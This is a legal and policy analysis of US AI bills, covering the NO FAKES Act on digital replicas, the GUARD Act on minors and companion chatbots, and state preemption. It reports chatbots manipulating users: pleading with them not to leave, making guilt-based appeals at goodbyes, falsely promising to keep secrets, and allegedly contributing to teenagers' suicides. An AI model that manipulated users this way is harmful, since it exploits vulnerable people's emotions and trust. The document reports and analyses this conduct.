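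In July 2025, CDT (2025) and eight other groups focused on satire. They pointed out that a takedown notice did not have to be objectively reasonable, which is still true. They also objected to the subpoenas, which remain in the bill. Their main example was an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris speaking in front of a hammer and sickle, which Donald Trump had posted on X in 2024. They warned that Harris, her representative or "any member of the public" could demand its removal. Under the 2026 text, however, only the right holder or someone entitled to act for them can send a notice, and an agent must swear to having that authority. The rest of the example is persuasive, because X would have had little reason to defend the post.

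CDT signed the June 2026 letter along with the ACLU, EFF, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and others. According to EFF, the signatories objected that the bill does not protect a platform's judgment about what counts as satire, commentary or news, and that a wrong guess could cost a platform up to $750,000 per work. That figure is the worst case, since a platform with a working takedown system would have a good argument for the lower amount. The underlying complaint is correct, however, and seems easy to fix. Congress could extend the existing protection for reasonable mistakes to cover the exceptions as well as the definition.

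### The strict scrutiny argument

The 2024 signatories gave the fullest constitutional argument against the bill. They argued first that the right is content-based, because whether a video is unlawful depends on whom it depicts, and next that much of what the bill covers is protected speech. Ramsey (2024), a law professor who testified on an earlier draft, noted that the government may regulate replicas used in obscenity, child pornography, fraud and misleading commercial speech. The replica of the governor in her rowing boat fits none of these categories, and the bill does not require proof that a replica deceived or harmed anyone.

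If both premises hold, the bill must pass strict scrutiny. Protecting performers' livelihoods and preventing impersonation may well be compelling interests, but the signatories argued that the bill serves a long list of interests and is not narrowly tailored to any of them. By default, it requires permission for every replica, and speakers must work out whether their use is "materially relevant" to a news report or includes more than "some degree of fictionalization". The signatories added that laws on fraud, privacy and false advertising already cover much of the harm.

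Supporters can challenge the first premise. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, which suggests that the law can stop people from using a whole performance without permission. A fake song by a living singer is similar. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* defends the bill along these lines, as a law about "a digital clone" and not about referring to or depicting someone. The distinction has some force, since a cartoonist or a human impressionist could still mock the governor freely.

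But a digital clone can also be a way to depict someone, as in the flood video. Courts accept copyright's limits on speech partly because copyright has an open-ended fair use defence, whereas this bill has a closed list of exceptions. A court would probably uphold the bill as applied to a counterfeit song or a fraudulent advertisement, but find it much harder to do so for political commentary.

The signatories' other constitutional objection is weaker. They argued that Congress may grant intellectual property rights only in writings and discoveries, and that a person's face is a fact. But Congress has long used its power over interstate commerce to protect trademarks, which are not writings or discoveries in that sense either.

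### What existing law leaves out

A sponsor of the bill, however, said at a Senate hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* that state publicity laws often focus on celebrities and "leave ordinary people without a remedy". According to the law firm blog Byte Back, every state recognises some right of publicity, but its scope varies widely, and eight states have laws specifically on AI replicas.

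The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) gives the example of a Baltimore high school principal whose athletic director allegedly used AI to fake a recording of him making racist remarks. The police arrested the director, and the principal could presumably have sued for defamation, but he could not make platforms remove the recording because Section 230 protected them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have helped him either, since it covers only intimate images, as the performers' union SAG-AFTRA points out in *Support the NO FAKES Act*.

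An association of voice actors told the sponsors that AI makes voices easy to copy without consent or payment. Actors who are not famous may struggle under a publicity law written for celebrities, and a cloned audiobook narration can take work from them without being defamatory or fraudulent. This is the best case for a new federal right, but it supports a law against replicas that replace paid performances better than a rule covering everyone's face in every setting. CDT and its co-signatories asked for narrower laws of this kind in 2024 and 2025 but did not draft one, so their alternative is hard to assess.

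YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI endorse the bill, but NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that it would not even create a single national standard. The bill would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. It would also preserve state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, regardless of when those laws were passed.

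### California's election deepfake laws and *Kohls v. Bonta*

States have less freedom to regulate election deepfakes than that exemption suggests, because their laws must still satisfy the First Amendment. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI clone of her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws.

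One law, AB 2839, applied to people who posted election deepfakes. In the 120 days before an election, it prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, materially deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could sue.

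Kohls challenged the law, and a federal trial judge blocked most of it in October 2024 before striking it down in August 2025. The judge found that it was content-based and failed strict scrutiny because it covered far more than defamation and because letting people rebut fakes publicly would have been less restrictive. The required label would also have filled Kohls's whole screen and ruined the joke. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) reports that the court rejected both the restrictions on political content and the disclosure requirements, and emphasised that satire, parody and criticism of officials remain protected when made with new technology.

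The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The same judge held that Section 230 barred it. A state cannot override Section 230, but Congress can create exceptions to it, and the NO FAKES Act would do so through its intellectual property label. A platform that could have ignored a California order to remove the flood video would therefore have to take the governor's notice under the federal act seriously.

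*Kohls* supports CDT's strict scrutiny argument but does not settle it, because one trial court's decision does not bind others and the NO FAKES Act exempts satire without requiring a label. The ruling also allows for narrower election laws. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, so a ban on faking an election official's voice to announce the wrong polling date would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

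## The GUARD Act, children's use of chatbots and state AI laws

The GUARD Act would ban anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, emotional support or another personal relationship. Unlike deepfake laws, which restrict what people show to others, the bill would restrict private conversations between a person and a machine. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026.

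The committee rewrote the bill when approving it, so many descriptions are out of date. Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced a House version the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Senate bill is awaiting floor action, according to the campaign page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, and does not appear to have received a vote by early December 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

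The GUARD Act also has rival bills in Congress. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed its own package of online child safety bills on 29 June. A Senate committee later advanced four competing bills on addictive design and chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators had called the House package "toothless".

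### What the committee's version requires

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes narrow tools, such as an airline's booking assistant that cannot discuss anything else. A chatbot is an "AI companion" if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and also meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection for the user or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

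Companies would have to require an account to use any AI companion and verify that each user is an adult. When the act took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, which would be repeated periodically. A company could accept a government identity document, or age information from a bank, app store or device account that rests on such a document. It could also use any other commercially reasonable method of determining whether someone is an adult, which might include a face scan. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could collect only the data it needed for the check and could not sell it.

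If the check showed that a user was a minor, the company would have to block access to the companion. Parents could not consent on the child's behalf.

The original bill required accounts and age checks for all chatbots. The committee limited both requirements to companion chatbots but kept some duties for every chatbot. Each would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is an AI system, and regularly tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It could never claim to be human or a licensed professional.

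A company that breaks these rules could face a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original version. The bill also creates two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. One covers making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence.

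A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT could fall inside or outside the companion definition. If a 16-year-old asks for help with an equation and the chatbot gives the answer, nobody would call that companionship. But suppose she adds that she cannot concentrate because her father is ill, and the chatbot says it is sorry and asks how she is coping. The chatbot has then engaged with an emotional disclosure, and a court might or might not decide that it has also simulated an emotional interaction.

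A company that wanted to avoid legal risk could check every user's age or train its chatbot to offer a helpline number and change the subject. The second option would probably be cheaper, but it would also make the chatbot less helpful to adults. The same incentive leads platforms to remove lawful posts.

### Branum's objections

Branum criticised the bill at the ITIF panel on 16 June 2026, calling it "uniquely vulnerable to First Amendment challenge" and warning against bundling it with other AI legislation (Burns, 2026, *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?*). Nobody Burns quotes from the panel defended a ban.

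She mainly argued that a rule against emotionally resonant replies restricts speech, even if lawmakers describe it as regulating a product feature. She said she cared most about emotionally resonant speech, and that the restriction was "like telling kids they could only watch documentaries, not action movies". The comparison fits the law well because the Supreme Court protected minors' access to violent video games in *Brown*, and the companion definition depends partly on whether a chatbot's words suggest affection. A court would therefore probably treat the ban as content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

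But a chatbot, unlike an action film, can detect that a user is lonely and ask her to stay. Branum herself said that people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, and that it is "inherently a different kind of technology". This difference may justify rules against particular kinds of manipulation, but it is a weaker justification for a ban that also covers a language-tutoring chatbot with a name and a personality.

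The ban is harder to defend because it makes no exception for parental consent. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute pointed out at the panel that it would shut out even a 17-year-old whose parents approved of these tools. Congress also has a narrower proposal, the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in April. It relies on consent requirements, transparency and parental controls that vary by age, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. A judge could cite the bill as evidence that a less restrictive law was available.

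Branum also objected to age verification, which she called a "papers, please" intervention. She said that not everyone has a government identity document and that children often have had no reason to get one. Under the committee's version, however, a child with a document would still be barred from using the companion, so the burden would fall on adults who cannot prove their age. Her point about children applies better to laws that allow access for teenagers but not younger children.

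The bill's alternatives to identity documents would help some of these adults, but not all. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute told the panel that even the best age-checking technology makes errors, and that people it misclassifies would have to produce documents. If a service had ten million adult users and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them as minors, 100,000 people would have to do so. Some would be using the chatbot to discuss an illness or a failing marriage, and might give up the conversation rather than attach their identity to it.

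Age limits are also easy to evade if companies enforce them loosely. Burns cites research finding that more than 85 percent of Australian children under 16 still used restricted social media platforms despite a national ban. Few had to show official identification, and many lied about their age. The finding is only partly relevant to the GUARD Act, which would not accept a typed birth date. Stricter checks would probably keep more children out and intrude more on adults' privacy.

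### *Garcia* and whether chatbot output is speech

Branum's constitutional argument assumes that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Courts have barely considered this. She said in June that there had been "exactly one ruling", apparently referring to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida for wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that the company had made its chatbots seem human and kept children talking to them without adequate safeguards.

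The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. In May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did not rule that the output was unprotected. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about the ideas or expression within it.

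CDT and EFF later filed a joint brief. They argued that chatbot output can reflect human expression, because developers choose the training data, reward some answers over others and write standing instructions for the model, while users write the prompts. They added that people have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produces it. They warned that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

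The right to receive information is the stronger of these arguments. A developer who trains a chatbot to be warm has not chosen the sentence that harms a child, so it is hard to call that sentence the developer's expression. But readers have an interest in receiving an answer whether or not a human wrote it. The brief also accepted that the government may regulate chatbots if it tailors the rules to the harm.

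In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling. Branum advised against reading it "as an opening to do whatever they want". That is fair, since it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, but the ruling also gives little support to her own side.

### The case for the ban

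Supporters of the bill can point to families' accounts. In September 2025, six weeks before Hawley introduced the bill, Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee he chaired. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A few cases cannot establish how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, but the harm is irreversible, and a parent might reasonably object to waiting several years for better data.

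Supporters can also doubt that companies will fix the problem themselves. At the ITIF panel, Withrow recommended watching how the products develop, arguing that no company wants to be the one whose chatbot encourages someone to come to harm. Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, but only a year after Garcia sued and one day after Hawley introduced his bill. McQue reports that technology companies are also trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

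ITIF, which opposes the bill, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that many AI companions can benefit minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. This may be true of well-designed services, but the argument is of little help to parents who cannot tell which services are well designed.

The best legal precedent for the age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. But the ruling relied on states' power to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them. A sympathetic reply about a sick father is not obscene, even for minors, so *Brown* seems the closer precedent for the companion ban.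 The bill's criminal provisions are much easier to defend because they concern sexual conduct with minors and incitement to self-harm or violence.

Branum worried that Congress would invest in a bill that fails in court "and then we're left with nothing". The committee's version lowers that risk with a clause preserving the remaining provisions if a court finds one unconstitutional. If a court struck down the ban, the chatbot disclosures and the new crimes could remain in force.

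### Privacy and design rules instead of a ban

When asked at the panel what she would prefer, Branum called privacy "the name of the game" and said it was a way to protect people that would survive constitutional challenge. A rule against selling a child's confessions to advertisers does not single out a subject or tone, because it applies whether the child was discussing suicide or football. Privacy laws can still be unconstitutional. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling doctors' prescription records and using them for marketing, because the law targeted particular speakers and messages.

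CDT has set out more detailed proposals. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, catalogue 37 manipulative design practices that could apply to chatbots. The report lists Branum among nine contributors, not as an author. Its authors gathered existing lists of such practices from research on websites, games and other technologies, selected the ones relevant to chatbots, and worked out how each might appear in a conversation. They then looked for examples in current products and sorted the patterns into five groups:

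| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promised a tester that it would not "tell a soul" her secret, though companies may review chats |
| Misleading information | Replika, a companion app, advertised a companion that "truly cares" |
| Reduced autonomy | Replika rewarded users for logging in on consecutive days |
| False emotional connection | A companion app pleaded with a user not to leave |
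| Coercive monetisation | Replika sent blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not view without paying |

The strongest evidence comes from a separate study cited in the report, in which De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots appealed to users' guilt or fear of missing out in 37 percent of conversations that users tried to end. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

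The catalogue does not measure how common the other practices are or how much harm they do. Some of the examples come from prompts that the researchers tried, and chatbots may answer the same prompt differently next time. The researchers had not seen a chatbot demand payment to let a user keep something they already had, and they had no evidence that companies deliberately exploited users' emotional vulnerability. Some examples are also debatable. When a user wanted advice about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. The report classes this as prompting people to share too much, though most users would probably find the question sensible.

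Joshi and colleagues ask developers to collect only the data a service needs, make privacy the default, and let users review and delete what the company holds. They also recommend natural breaks in conversations, clearly labelled advertising, and simulated emotion only for users who choose it. These are recommendations to companies, so they raise no First Amendment problem. A law requiring users to opt in to simulated emotion would again regulate speech by its emotional tone, though the speech would remain available to anyone who wanted it.

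Under privacy rules, companies would gain less from getting children to confide in chatbots, but the rules would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt himself. A law that relied on privacy rules would need a separate provision for that danger, perhaps like the GUARD Act's second crime.

Several states have been looking for rules that go further than disclosure but stop short of a ban. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the ITIF panel that outright bans were the exception among the roughly 100 bills she had tracked in 2026. The newer bills address self-harm content, emotional dependence and chatbots that encourage children to keep secrets from trusted adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for the legislature, recommends targeting design features rather than content.

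Branum's argument suggests that this distinction will not always hold. A limit on late-night notifications regulates design, whatever the notifications contain, but a rule against a chatbot saying it will miss the user also regulates speech. Calling the second rule a design rule would not settle whether it is constitutional, though it might survive strict scrutiny if lawmakers confined it to minors and had good evidence of harm.

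### Who should write the rules

Branum also told the panel that she hoped the federal government would leave "space for states to regulate". In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. CDT (2025) opposed this moratorium in its June newsletter, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Matsui (2025) reminded congressional leaders of that vote in November, when supporters were trying to revive the moratorium through a defence bill.

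The industry's case for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is partly practical. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Senate leaders that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a single national framework and preserve America's lead in AI. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. A small developer would struggle to follow dozens of different definitions of a companion chatbot. But the moratorium would have removed state protections before Congress had agreed on a replacement, which it still has not done.

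President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to displace state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have kept legislating.

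In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves state protections for minors, so it should leave most children's chatbot laws in place. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

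The Democrats' victory in the November midterms has strengthened the states' position. That month Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would remain in force. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects this obstacle to favour lighter regulation.

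The GUARD Act already contains a floor of this kind, because it preserves state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. So although Branum opposes the bill, it gives her much of what she wants on preemption. But someone has to decide which law protects people more. A state might let teenagers use AI companions, forbid companies from keeping their conversations, and require no identity checks. Branum could plausibly call that law more protective than the GUARD Act, while Hawley could call it weaker, and the bill does not explain how a court should choose.
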